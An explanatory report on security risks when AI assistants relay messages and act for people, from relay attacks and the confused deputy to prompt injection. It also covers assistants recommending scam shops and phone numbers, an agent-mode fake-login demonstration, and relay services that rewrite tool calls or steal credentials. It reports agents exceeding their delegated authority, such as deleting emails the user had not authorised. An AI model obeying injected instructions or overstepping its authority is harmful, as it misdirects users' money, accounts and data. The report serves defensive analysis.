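# Risks when AI assistants relay messages and act for people in conversations

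## Relays, interception and delegated authority

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that reads, writes or acts for a person or an organisation. People now let assistants answer their email, bargain with sellers, make phone calls and pay bills. The people on the other side then have to decide whether a person meant what the assistant said. Go-betweens caused problems long before language models existed, and most of the established computer security terms for those problems still apply.

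Take a small exchange. Maya owes a plumber $180. She types to her assistant that it should settle the bill and tell the plumber she would rather not book the second visit yet. Her words, or words that stand in for them, then pass through other hands at six points:

1. Her phone sends the request to the company that runs the assistant, sometimes by way of another service in between.
2. The language model interprets the request: which plumber, which bill, and how firm "rather not" is.
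3. The assistant searches her inbox and reads the invoice, a text that somebody other than Maya wrote.
4. The assistant composes a new message, which Maya may never see.
5. A messaging service carries it to the plumber, whose own assistant may summarise it for him.
6. A bank or payment company receives an order to move $180 from software that presents Maya's permission.

If Maya had messaged and paid the plumber herself, she would still have gone through a phone network, a messaging service and a bank, but none of them would have reworded her message or decided what she meant.

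Maya is the *principal*, the person the assistant acts for. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, defines a principal as a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources an assistant should represent or act upon. The plumber is the *counterparty*, the person, business or agent on the other side. *Delegation* is Maya's grant of limited authority to her assistant. The idea comes from the law of agency. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the American Law Institute's definition, in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software fits that definition only by analogy, but the same limits apply. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a delegation to an AI agent should specify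 who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes, and the agent should have its own identity instead of passing for its user.

### Interception, replay and relay

In a *man-in-the-middle attack*, someone secretly reads or alters what passes between two parties while each believes they are dealing directly with the other. An attacker between Maya and the plumber could change only the account number on the invoice, so that Maya's payment goes to the wrong account. The usual defence is encryption together with a certificate, a document in which a trusted third party vouches that a given key belongs to a given website or company. This protects messages only while they travel between two endpoints. The company that runs Maya's assistant is an endpoint, so her text is readable there.

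A *replay attack* needs less access. The attacker records a valid message and sends it again later, without having to read it or forge anything. A bank might then carry out the same payment order twice. Receivers defend themselves by requiring a new number or a timestamp in every message and refusing any message they have seen before.

Freshness does not protect against a *relay attack*, in which the attacker forwards genuine messages between two parties, live and unaltered, to gain something neither meant to give. The standard demonstration is Drimer and Murdoch's *Keep your enemies close* (2007), which attacked Chip & PIN, the British system for card payments. In their scenario, Alice puts her card into a restaurant's terminal to pay $20 for lunch. The waiter has tampered with the terminal so that it connects to his accomplice, Carol, instead of the bank. Carol is at a jeweller's, about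 to buy a $2,000 ring with a counterfeit card. The equipment forwards each request from the jeweller's terminal to Alice's card across town and sends the card's response back. Alice types her PIN, and Carol types it again at the jeweller's. Alice is charged for the ring and not for her lunch. The equipment cost less than $500, and the attack worked on the live system.

Everything the bank checked was true. The card was genuine and the PIN was correct. Alice's card had computed a new code for that purchase from the transaction details, using a secret key that only the card and the bank hold, and nobody had altered the code on the way. The thieves did not break any cryptography, so stronger cryptography would not have protected her. The bank could not check whether the card was in the jeweller's shop or whether Alice had seen the price. She relied on the thieves' terminal to show her the amount.

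*Keep your enemies close* traces the relay trick to a chess example that the mathematician John Conway published in 1976. A novice who doesn't know the rules challenges two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other. The novice will beat one of them or draw with both. The grandmasters are really playing each other, but each is mistaken about who the opponent is.

Drimer and Murdoch's remedy was *distance bounding*, in which the terminal sends the card a challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a late reply means that the card is farther away than it should be. Their prototype detected quite small increases in distance. Keyless cars have the same weakness. In tests that the German automobile club ADAC published in 2024, relay equipment unlocked and started 629 of 698 models. The models that resisted used a type of radio that measures the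 distance to the key.

Distance bounding, which times a card's replies to check that it is near the payment terminal, does not work for assistants. A bank card should be in the shop where its owner is paying, so distance is a sign of fraud. An assistant legitimately runs in a data centre far from both its principal and the counterparty, so a delay or detour is not evidence of fraud. A defence instead has to tie the message to its purpose, meaning the specific payee, sum and purchase.

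### What signatures and access tokens prove

A *digital signature* is one way of making that tie. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the secret key with a text to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if even one character of the text changes. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the key's owner did the signing, understood the text, signed it today, or meant it for the person now reading it. For example, many British bank cards in 2007 carried a signature that the bank had made once over the account details. Because this authentic signature never changed, a thief could copy it and replay it to a terminal that was not in contact with the bank.

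An *access token* is a digital pass that lets software use an account within set limits without holding the password. Most tokens follow a standard named OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering authorisation tokens. Suppose Maya connects the assistant to her email. She logs in with the email provider, which lists the permissions the assistant is requesting, such as reading and sending messages. If she agrees, the provider issues the assistant a token for those actions only. She can cancel the token later without changing her password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to outside tools and data, uses OAuth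 as its primary method of authorising agents.

An access token proves that the account holder once allowed the software to do a certain kind of thing, such as send email, but not that she wanted a particular email sent. *Artificial Id* (2026) states more generally that holding a user's credential is insufficient evidence that the user authorised a given action. Establishing this also requires knowing which agent started the action, what authority the user had delegated to that agent, and which part of the delegation covered the action. This gap matters more when an account allows an agent to do more, as with agents in US bank accounts. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to narrow the gap with signed records called mandates.

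No general standard closes this gap yet. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry, among other things, how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey the intent behind the action, and how to bind its actions to a human's approval. The NIST centre in charge, NCCoE, still lists the project as soliciting comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI).

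### The confused deputy and prompt injection

The attacks so far come from someone in the channel, but harm can also come from a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story he described as nearly true from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the notes. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the notes there and the billing information was lost.

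Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote the notes had been correct until the engineers added the new permission. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and could not mark which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare's patch let programs switch explicitly between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred the *capability*, an object that both names a file and carries permission to use it. A customer could then give the compiler permission to write only to files the customer already controlled, which would have excluded the billing file.

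*Prompt injection* is text from an outsider that an AI system treats as an instruction from its principal, which makes the system a confused deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it, and the model complies. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it completely because a database can process commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. David C therefore regards these models as "inherently confusable" deputies, and thinks developers will probably never be able to rule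 out prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

Maya's assistant is exposed on both counts because it has authority over her email and money, and it must open a stranger's invoice to do its job. The plumber cannot give orders to Maya's bank, just as the Tymshare customer could not write to the billing file, but a sentence in the invoice might lead the assistant to use its own access to her money. Anthropic points out that for assistants that browse the web, every page, embedded document and advertisement could carry such instructions. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

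The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports a much higher average of 19.6%, but its set includes older and smaller models. Newer models were not reliably safer in that benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

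The best recent results are far better. The technology news site The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a broader test, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time. This is progress, but a 2% success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can write to a million inboxes.

For this reason David C would rather limit the damage than trust a filter. The article recommends, for example, that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This rule is simple, and an assistant that only summarises email loses little by following it. But Maya's assistant could not pay her plumber, because once it opened his invoice it would have no more power over her account than he does. The remaining option is to confine the model with ordinary software outside it, for instance by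 allowing payments only to payees she has approved and only below a limit.

### The four questions

The cases in the following sections use quite different technologies, but the same four questions apply to all of them. A case can have a problem on any one of these questions even if it has none on the other three.

| Question | What it asks | A case in which it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who speaks? | The plumber believes Maya typed the message. Her assistant wrote it, with her permission and as she wished. |
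| Authority | Who allowed it? | The assistant also pays an older bill that Maya had not mentioned but would gladly have paid. |
| Integrity | Is the message unaltered? | The assistant sends what Maya wanted, and someone on the way changes the account number. |
| Intent | Did the principal want this? | Maya has allowed any payment to the plumber under $200, and the assistant pays a bill she was disputing. |

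Most real attacks involve more than one of these failures. Someone who impersonates Maya also lacks her permission. In the smart-card relay, identity fails at the jeweller's because Carol is not the cardholder, and intent fails at the restaurant because Alice meant to pay only for lunch. Integrity holds throughout, because the messages are relayed unaltered.

Signatures and certificates work well for verifying who sent a message and whether it was altered. Verifying what an assistant is authorized to do is harder, because people state its limits in loose everyday language. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete and finds that it has already deleted some. She lost only unimportant promotions, but she had not allowed the agent to delete anything. To study this behavior, they built 286 tasks that an agent could complete either within its limits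 or by overstepping them. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. All the tasks were derived from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, so the figure measures performance in situations known to cause problems and does not estimate the rate in everyday use.

An assistant's authority to act is separate from the user's intent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a principal may do something from whether the act is relevant to the declared task, and a system can check both against written rules. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that nobody can verify whether the user wanted the result. A system can predict that a payment will stay under budget and confirm afterwards that it did, but it cannot confirm what the user had in mind, and a user who doesn't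 complain may only have put up with the outcome. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report a plain pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of the match with intent.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) sets aside the user's state of mind and works with three things that software can record: the request as expressed, the system's reading of it, and the part of that reading which policy permits. This is workable, but if the system misreads the request, the error can pass every later check. That risk matters little for a plumber's bill, since Maya can check the payee and the amount before approving them. It matters more for open-ended errands, where she delegated the choice because she did not want to make it.

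### A go-between that people invite in

In the textbook cases, the attacker is hidden and unwelcome, and any change to the message is evidence of an attack. Maya chose her assistant, and rewriting is part of its job, so a change is no longer evidence that something is wrong. A signature on the assistant's message protects the assistant's wording, which may already differ from hers.

The position a model expresses often departs from the one it was given. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a position on a debate topic, on a five-step scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and had it write an argument for that position. A fresh copy of the model then read the argument and picked the step it expressed. Across 112 topics, none of the nine models tested recovered the original position more than 70% of the time in the default setup, where guessing would give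 20%. The best result after various remedies was 77.5%. Mild positions were preserved least well. GPT-5.4 almost always preserved "agree strongly" but preserved "agree" in only 14.7% of cases, and in the rest the position usually came out stronger. Human readers might also confuse neighbouring steps, and the study compared models with people on only one topic. Still, Maya's "rather not yet" is the sort of mild position at risk, and the plumber could receive it as a refusal.

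Messages lose more detail when they pass through longer chains of assistants. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had a language model retell a short news article containing 26 marked details 100 times in succession. About nine details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and the main sum of money tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out. The model was told to share the important parts, which encourages cutting, and an everyday message such as a bill would not pass through 100 assistants. More worryingly, people in these experiments rated the processed texts as more credible and more polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a design meant to be faithful, in which a model interviews the sender and then answers the recipient's questions.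 The models produced inconsistent records from identical input and sometimes invented citations.

Unlike a tampered card terminal, an assistant can also be persuaded, and it can overstep without anyone planting a hidden command. In a matched comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary task pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not, but this is a correlation, and the more careful agents may have been the ones that asked. Bhatia and Neuman also warn that a system that stops for confirmation too often trains people to approve without reading.

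## Assistants that send their users to fraudsters

A fraudster can exploit someone else's assistant without giving it any instructions, so the fraud need not involve prompt injection. For example, a website may falsely claim to be a well-known shop. If the assistant repeats that claim while doing what its user asked, the user may type card details into a criminal's checkout page. In 2026, ChatGPT repeated such claims for websites that copied a British shoe shop.

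### The Russell & Bromley copies

Russell & Bromley, a shoe and handbag retailer founded in 1879, went into administration on 21 January 2026. In this British procedure, insolvency specialists take over a company that cannot pay its debts. The official notice, The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2026), covers the subsidiary that ran the online shop. The retailer Next paid £2.5 million for the brand and kept three of the stores, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Online sales paused while the website was being prepared for transfer to Next, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Next takes over Russell & Bromley brand, key London stores* (2026), and the standalone site later came down. On its help page *What is the current status of Russell & Bromley?*, Next says it owns the brand's web addresses and plans to operate the brand "in the near future", and it invites customers to shop with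 Next in the meantime.

People kept searching for the old shop, and fraudsters put up copies of its website with discounts of up to 80%. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. The answer gave product suggestions, prices and source links, some of which led to the copies (Retail Gazette, *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*, 2026). Ask Silver also found ChatGPT citing fake versions of Dunelm, a homeware chain. Dunelm was still trading from its own website, so the lack of a genuine site cannot fully explain why ChatGPT cited fakes.

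OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, and Next said it was working to have them taken down. Both measures deal with addresses already reported. A fraudster can register a new address cheaply, and Ask Silver had found at least four fraudulent ones for Russell & Bromley alone.

Actual losses are much harder to establish. The sites take payment for goods that never arrive and receive hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, according to *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a joint statement by Ask Silver and National Trading Standards, the body that coordinates consumer protection in England and Wales. But visitors may not buy anything, and the statement doesn't give the number of purchases or the amount of money lost.

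National fraud statistics do not fill the gap. The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up 395% from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the British security think tank RUSI, instead quotes a 370% increase in reports from the full police assessment.

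These figures mostly cover other kinds of fraud. The largest group of reports concerned investment fraud, often with AI-generated videos of public figures who seemed to endorse a scheme. The average loss was about £10,000 per report, much more than a handbag usually costs. The police mention fake websites among the uses of AI, but their figures do not show how many victims an assistant had sent to such sites. The reporting year had also ended before Ask Silver ran its test.

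### How the false claim gets through

An assistant that searches the web retrieves pages that seem to match the question, then writes an answer from them. A fraudster has to get a page into that first batch and make it look like a good source. The assistant then makes the fraudster's shop seem credible by naming it in a fluent answer to a user who already trusts the assistant. In the RUSI commentary, Abbasova notes that the system has probably done little to justify this trust. She argues that as people delegate more judgement, fraudsters have less need to fool them directly.

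OpenAI dealt with the fake shops by changing its search index, which would not remove anything a model had learned in training. This fits the search explanation better than the one from National Trading Standards, which says that criminals "poison" the models by planting documents in their training data. National Trading Standards cites research by Alexandra Souly and colleagues showing that relatively few documents can be enough, while Anna Jones of Ask Silver called poisoning only a possibility. The cause matters for repairs, because a company can delete an index entry quickly but would find it much harder to remove something from a trained model.

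Tests by the internet security company Netcraft also suggest that assistants pick up bad links through search. In 2025, Netcraft found that 34% of the sites that assistants gave for a brand did not belong to that brand, but these were mainly unclaimed or parked addresses that the models had made up. In June 2026, the bad links led to live sites that attackers controlled. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, incorrect citations now increasingly come from current web data.

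In the newer test, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7% (about 50) contained a malicious link. In one, the first link Copilot gave was a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. Another answer, to a question about the official website of the department store Kohl's, linked to a fake shop.

Shopping questions produced higher rates. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in November on a test by the company Podqi, which asked about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi defined "risky" more broadly than Netcraft did, including sellers of knockoffs, who may still send a product. It also asked about smaller brands, whose sites were the most likely to be replaced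 by a scam site in the answers. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable, and Perplexity's 15% should not be read as the share of its answers that lead to theft.

More troubling, Podqi found that when the assistants showed a risky site, they recommended it as a place to buy in 57% of answers, listed it without comment in 34%, and warned the shopper away in only 9%.

### False customer-service numbers

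Fraudulent telephone numbers in AI answers have had identifiable victims. Android Authority reported that Alex Rivlin, a business owner, wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise and called a number from Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above ordinary search results. He gave his card details to the person who answered, and unauthorised purchases then appeared on the card. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes another user, who was looking for help from Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service that has no telephone support. The supposed support worker asked the user to share their screen and accept a request for money.

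*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes the case of Marcia Hannon, who was arranging a trip for six travellers in their seventies and eighties. Swiss International Air Lines had changed a flight, so the group could no longer make its connection. The phone number on the tickets was disconnected, and the airline's online chat still had 47 people ahead of her after more than an hour. She then searched Google and called the number it displayed.

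A man answered at once, offered to change the tickets, and emailed a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo. Hannon signed it. Moments later American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a merchant with no connection to the airline. She reported the charge and learned that American Express had already flagged it as suspicious. It did not go through, even though she had approved it.

Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, regularly deals with travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google recommended. She adds that banks sometimes absorb the loss, but less often than before. These accounts show that the harm is real, but not how common it is. Victims may also not realise that anything went wrong. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), some of the false call centres carry out the task but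 charge far more than the official price.

That article describes research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, who detected active campaigns against 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. They studied real fraud, but counted the targeted brands, not the victims. Gizmodo reported that in earlier tests by the security company Aurascape, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews both gave out scam phone numbers for airlines.

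Some false phone numbers come from obscure websites, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026). Others are on hacked pages of respectable institutions, such as the government and university sites mentioned in Aurascape's announcement on Business Wire. A user who checks where a number came from may therefore find a source that looks more reliable than most.

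The companies' responses have been patchy. Google told Lasker and colleagues that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that rewards reports of security flaws. That rule is defensible for such a programme, since nobody had broken into Google, but several of the impersonated brands gave much the same reason for doing nothing. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. This is a weak reason, because a fault that appears in 2% of answers will usually not recur when someone repeats the question, but it will still reach many people.

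According to Morris's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*, Google has also said that it is strengthening its protection against spam in AI Overviews, and it advises users to check a number with a second search. A second search helps only if it turns up an independent source. It is safer to take the number from the company's own documents, but Hannon had started with those documents.

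Email summaries carry a similar risk, because a phishing message that a user might have distrusted in the original could look like a routine request once an assistant has condensed it. This would make the assistant-targeting emails that Barracuda found more effective, although finding them does not show that anyone lost money this way.

### Agent mode and the false login page

An assistant that operates a web browser can take its user to a fraudulent page. In *Double agents*, an article for the security company Red Canary, Walston demonstrated this with ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI released in July 2025. Walston called the attack "AI-in-the-middle".

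In agent mode, the assistant works in a browser that runs on remote machines. It follows typed instructions until it reaches a login screen, then asks the user to take control of the browser and log in, because OpenAI has instructed it not to handle passwords. In Walston's demonstration, the user starts the agent with a prompt that an attacker wrote. The agent opens a fake login page, presents it as the employer's official one, and asks the user to log in. The password then goes to the attacker.

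Handing over the browser is a sensible precaution because it keeps the password away from the agent. But it also makes login requests a normal part of using the product, so the request alone gives the user little reason for suspicion. The attack's name is slightly misleading, because the assistant in the middle is visible to the user and the attacker is at the far end, posing as the employer.

Walston calls the scenario hypothetical and reports no victims. The demonstration also contained warning signs, since the user could read the attacker's prompt and see the page's address. OpenAI already had some protections, including warnings about suspicious page content, but Walston found that an attacker could get around them.

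An employer's usual defences would probably not help, because the false page never passes through its network or opens on its computers. Walston recommends restricting access to agent mode and accepting logins only from verified devices and known networks. The login rule would stop many thieves who had obtained a password, but it would probably also lock out the agent when an employee had a good reason to use it.

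### Do assistants also catch scams?

People fell for fake shops long before chatbots, and a model that examines every page might detect signs of fraud that a hurried shopper misses. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search results. The same study found that material written specifically for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

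Models can also do well when their only task is detecting scams. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system by Nakano, Koide and Chiba that identifies scam sites in several languages with high accuracy, using each site's text, screenshots, address records and user reviews. Phone scams seem harder to detect. According to the same paper, Shen and colleagues found that models missed many of them and were prone to making things up.

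How well a model can spot a scam depends largely on the information it has. It can judge little from a web address alone, so *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) gave its models safety ratings from an outside service. Ask Silver's checker is also an AI tool, and it uses data from Google and the UK's financial regulator. National Trading Standards recommends the checker, but Friends Against Scams' *Ask Silver*, a public page for using it, carries a warning that the result may not be correct.

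The defence is right about AI's abilities but overstates how much shopping assistants currently use them. Podqi's results suggest that an assistant rarely volunteers a fraud check when a user just asks where to buy a bag. ChatGPT, the best performer, gave warnings in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. Assistants could run every shop through a checking service before listing it, which would be a smaller change than retraining a model. None of these studies compares the losses of people who shop with an assistant to those of people who use an ordinary search engine, so they don't show whether assistants make shopping safer or more dangerous overall.

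### Which of the four questions failed

The main failure was mistaken identity. The shops were not Russell & Bromley, the man on the phone did not work for Swiss, and Walston's login page did not belong to the employer. Users knew that they were dealing with ChatGPT or Google, and they extended their trust in a familiar product to a stranger they had found through it.

The assistant preserved the message's integrity, at least in the narrow sense, because it passed on the link or telephone number as it had found it. Encryption protects a false number as well as a true one. A fake copy of an online shop can even have a valid certificate, because the certificate authenticates the web address and not the brand in the logo.

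Rivlin never authorised the purchases that appeared on his card, but Hannon signed for the $4,500 payment, although she wanted her tickets changed. Checking only whether she had authorised the payment would have let it through. American Express stopped it because it examined the transaction itself and found it suspicious.

In all these cases a person still made the call, typed the password or approved the charge, and so could have noticed an 80% discount or an odd merchant name. The user loses that last chance when an agent completes the purchase. Agents are still a small part of retail, but the department store John Lewis says they now account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Product text can steer these agents too, and UK payment rules don't make clear who bears the loss when a fraudster has deceived only the software.

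## Services that alter messages between an assistant and its model

A company that carries the traffic between an assistant and its language model can change the model's answer before it reaches the assistant. This is easier than the method used by the fraudsters behind the fake shoe shops, who had to get the assistant to read a false page and hope that it would repeat the claim.

An assistant program on a phone or laptop usually relies on a model run by a provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It sends the provider a request over the internet through an API, a connection meant for software. The request contains the user's words, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may use. The provider returns the model's answer, which often includes a *tool call*, a structured instruction to run a command, send a message or make a payment. The assistant carries out the tool call, sends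 the result back to the model, and repeats the process until the task is done.

Tool calls are the most dangerous part of the model's answer to tamper with. If someone changes one on the way, the agent executes the changed version, and the harm depends on what its tools can reach, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). A coding agent can run commands with the full authority of the developer using it. Maya's assistant can pay a plumber, so a tool call would contain the payee's account number.

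### Why people add a relay

A *relay service*, also called a router or gateway, sits between the assistant and the provider. Unlike the attacker in a relay attack, it may change the messages it forwards. The customer opens an account with the relay and changes one setting so that the assistant sends its requests there. The relay picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage for billing.

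A relay is useful because it gives access to models from many companies through a single account and can switch to another provider when one fails. Well-known services such as OpenRouter work this way. Other relays mainly offer low prices, or access from countries that the provider does not serve. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found a package that offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The supply chain for such offers begins with merchants who source the accounts.

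The customers are not all bargain hunters. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

### Where the encryption ends

The assistant's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the provider are encrypted separately. The relay decrypts everything that passes between them, because it has to read each request to know where to send it. It can therefore read and alter messages like a man-in-the-middle attacker, but it doesn't have to break in because the customer entered its address as the destination. Stronger encryption on either connection would not prevent this.

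Messages may also pass through more relays than the customer knows about. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the router study described below, repeats that study's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company running the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four can read the whole exchange.

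A relay can expose its customers even when its operator is honest. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a relay program, and the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

The companies that run the models can have the same problem. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos planted credentials in about two million prompts and discovered breaches at three AI providers. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three had known about the breaches, and that the intruders tried some of the stolen keys within hours. According to *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026), OpenRouter then removed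 three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems.

A zero-retention label is a promise not to store prompts, and it does not stop an intruder from copying them. It also did not stop the Chinese provider MiniMax, which acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from customers' requests and visited some of them, including addresses from requests marked for zero retention, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

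### A test of 428 relays

Dragos caught people reading prompts. In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues also looked for relays that changed the answers. The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the security company Fuzzland and elsewhere, bought access to 28 paid relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free relays from public online communities.

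According to the commentary, the researchers opened an account with each relay and connected a coding agent to it on an isolated test computer. They gave the agent programming tasks, ran every tool call that came back, and watched for suspicious network connections and changes to files. They counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled, and did not count harmless reformatting.

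To detect theft, the researchers passed two kinds of bait through the relays: access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to a small wallet of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They owned both, so anyone else who used a key had probably taken it from the traffic.

| What the researchers observed | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Relay replaced a command with a malicious one | 1 | 8 |
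| Someone used a planted AWS key after it passed through the relay | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took cryptocurrency from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The theft from the wallet came to less than $50. The rows may overlap, so they do not add up to 27 bad relays.

These results establish that some relays, including a paid one, alter commands, but they are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The observed rate was 2.1% (nine of 428), but the researchers did not sample randomly from all relays. Most of the relays they tested came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source programs dominated the free group, and the study left out relays that serve large companies or admit customers by invitation. Even if the 28 paid relays had been a random sample of their own market, finding one bad case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

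The counts also give each relay equal weight, regardless of how many customers it has, so they cannot show what share of traffic is altered. They could be too low, because a relay that behaved well during the test may misbehave at other times. A stolen key also does not identify the thief, who could be the relay's operator, an intruder or someone further along the chain.

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives some idea of the market's size, although its summary puts the number at over 10,800, far below the 80,000 in its headline. A larger sample from the same marketplaces would narrow the statistical range but still not represent the relays that businesses use.

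A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), screened 3,332 responses from 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found no malicious additions. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2.1% of relays altered commands, about two in three samples of 20 relays would include none that did. Wu and colleagues also chose relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, and sent them harmless single requests with no credentials to steal. For these reasons, they warn against pooling their rates with those of other studies.

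They did find that nine of the 20 relays gave measurably different answers to factual questions than the official model, nearly always less accurate ones. Seven of the nine were among the ten cheapest, but the link with price was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A relay may have substituted a cheaper model, which would be a failure of identity, but added instructions or different settings could have the same effect. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that determine the bill) than the official service did. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round of testing although the request had forbidden them.

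Liu and colleagues also showed how customers of one relay can end up on another. They set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators began to send traffic through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking its user to approve them. A dishonest operator in the same position could have changed what those agents did without needing any user's approval.

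### A good answer, changed afterwards

AI companies put much of their safety effort into training models to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) that this training gives no protection against a dishonest relay. Training affects what the model writes, but a relay can replace a good answer with a harmful one before the agent acts on it.

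The team tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on its own isolated relay. The first tests used real bugs in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model wrote a fix, and the relay changed one edit so that the fix also opened a security hole. In about 60 runs, the altered code failed a hidden security check 69.0% of the time, against 10.5% for unaltered code. It passed the ordinary public tests 51.7% of the time, so at most 51.7% of the altered runs were both insecure and apparently successful.

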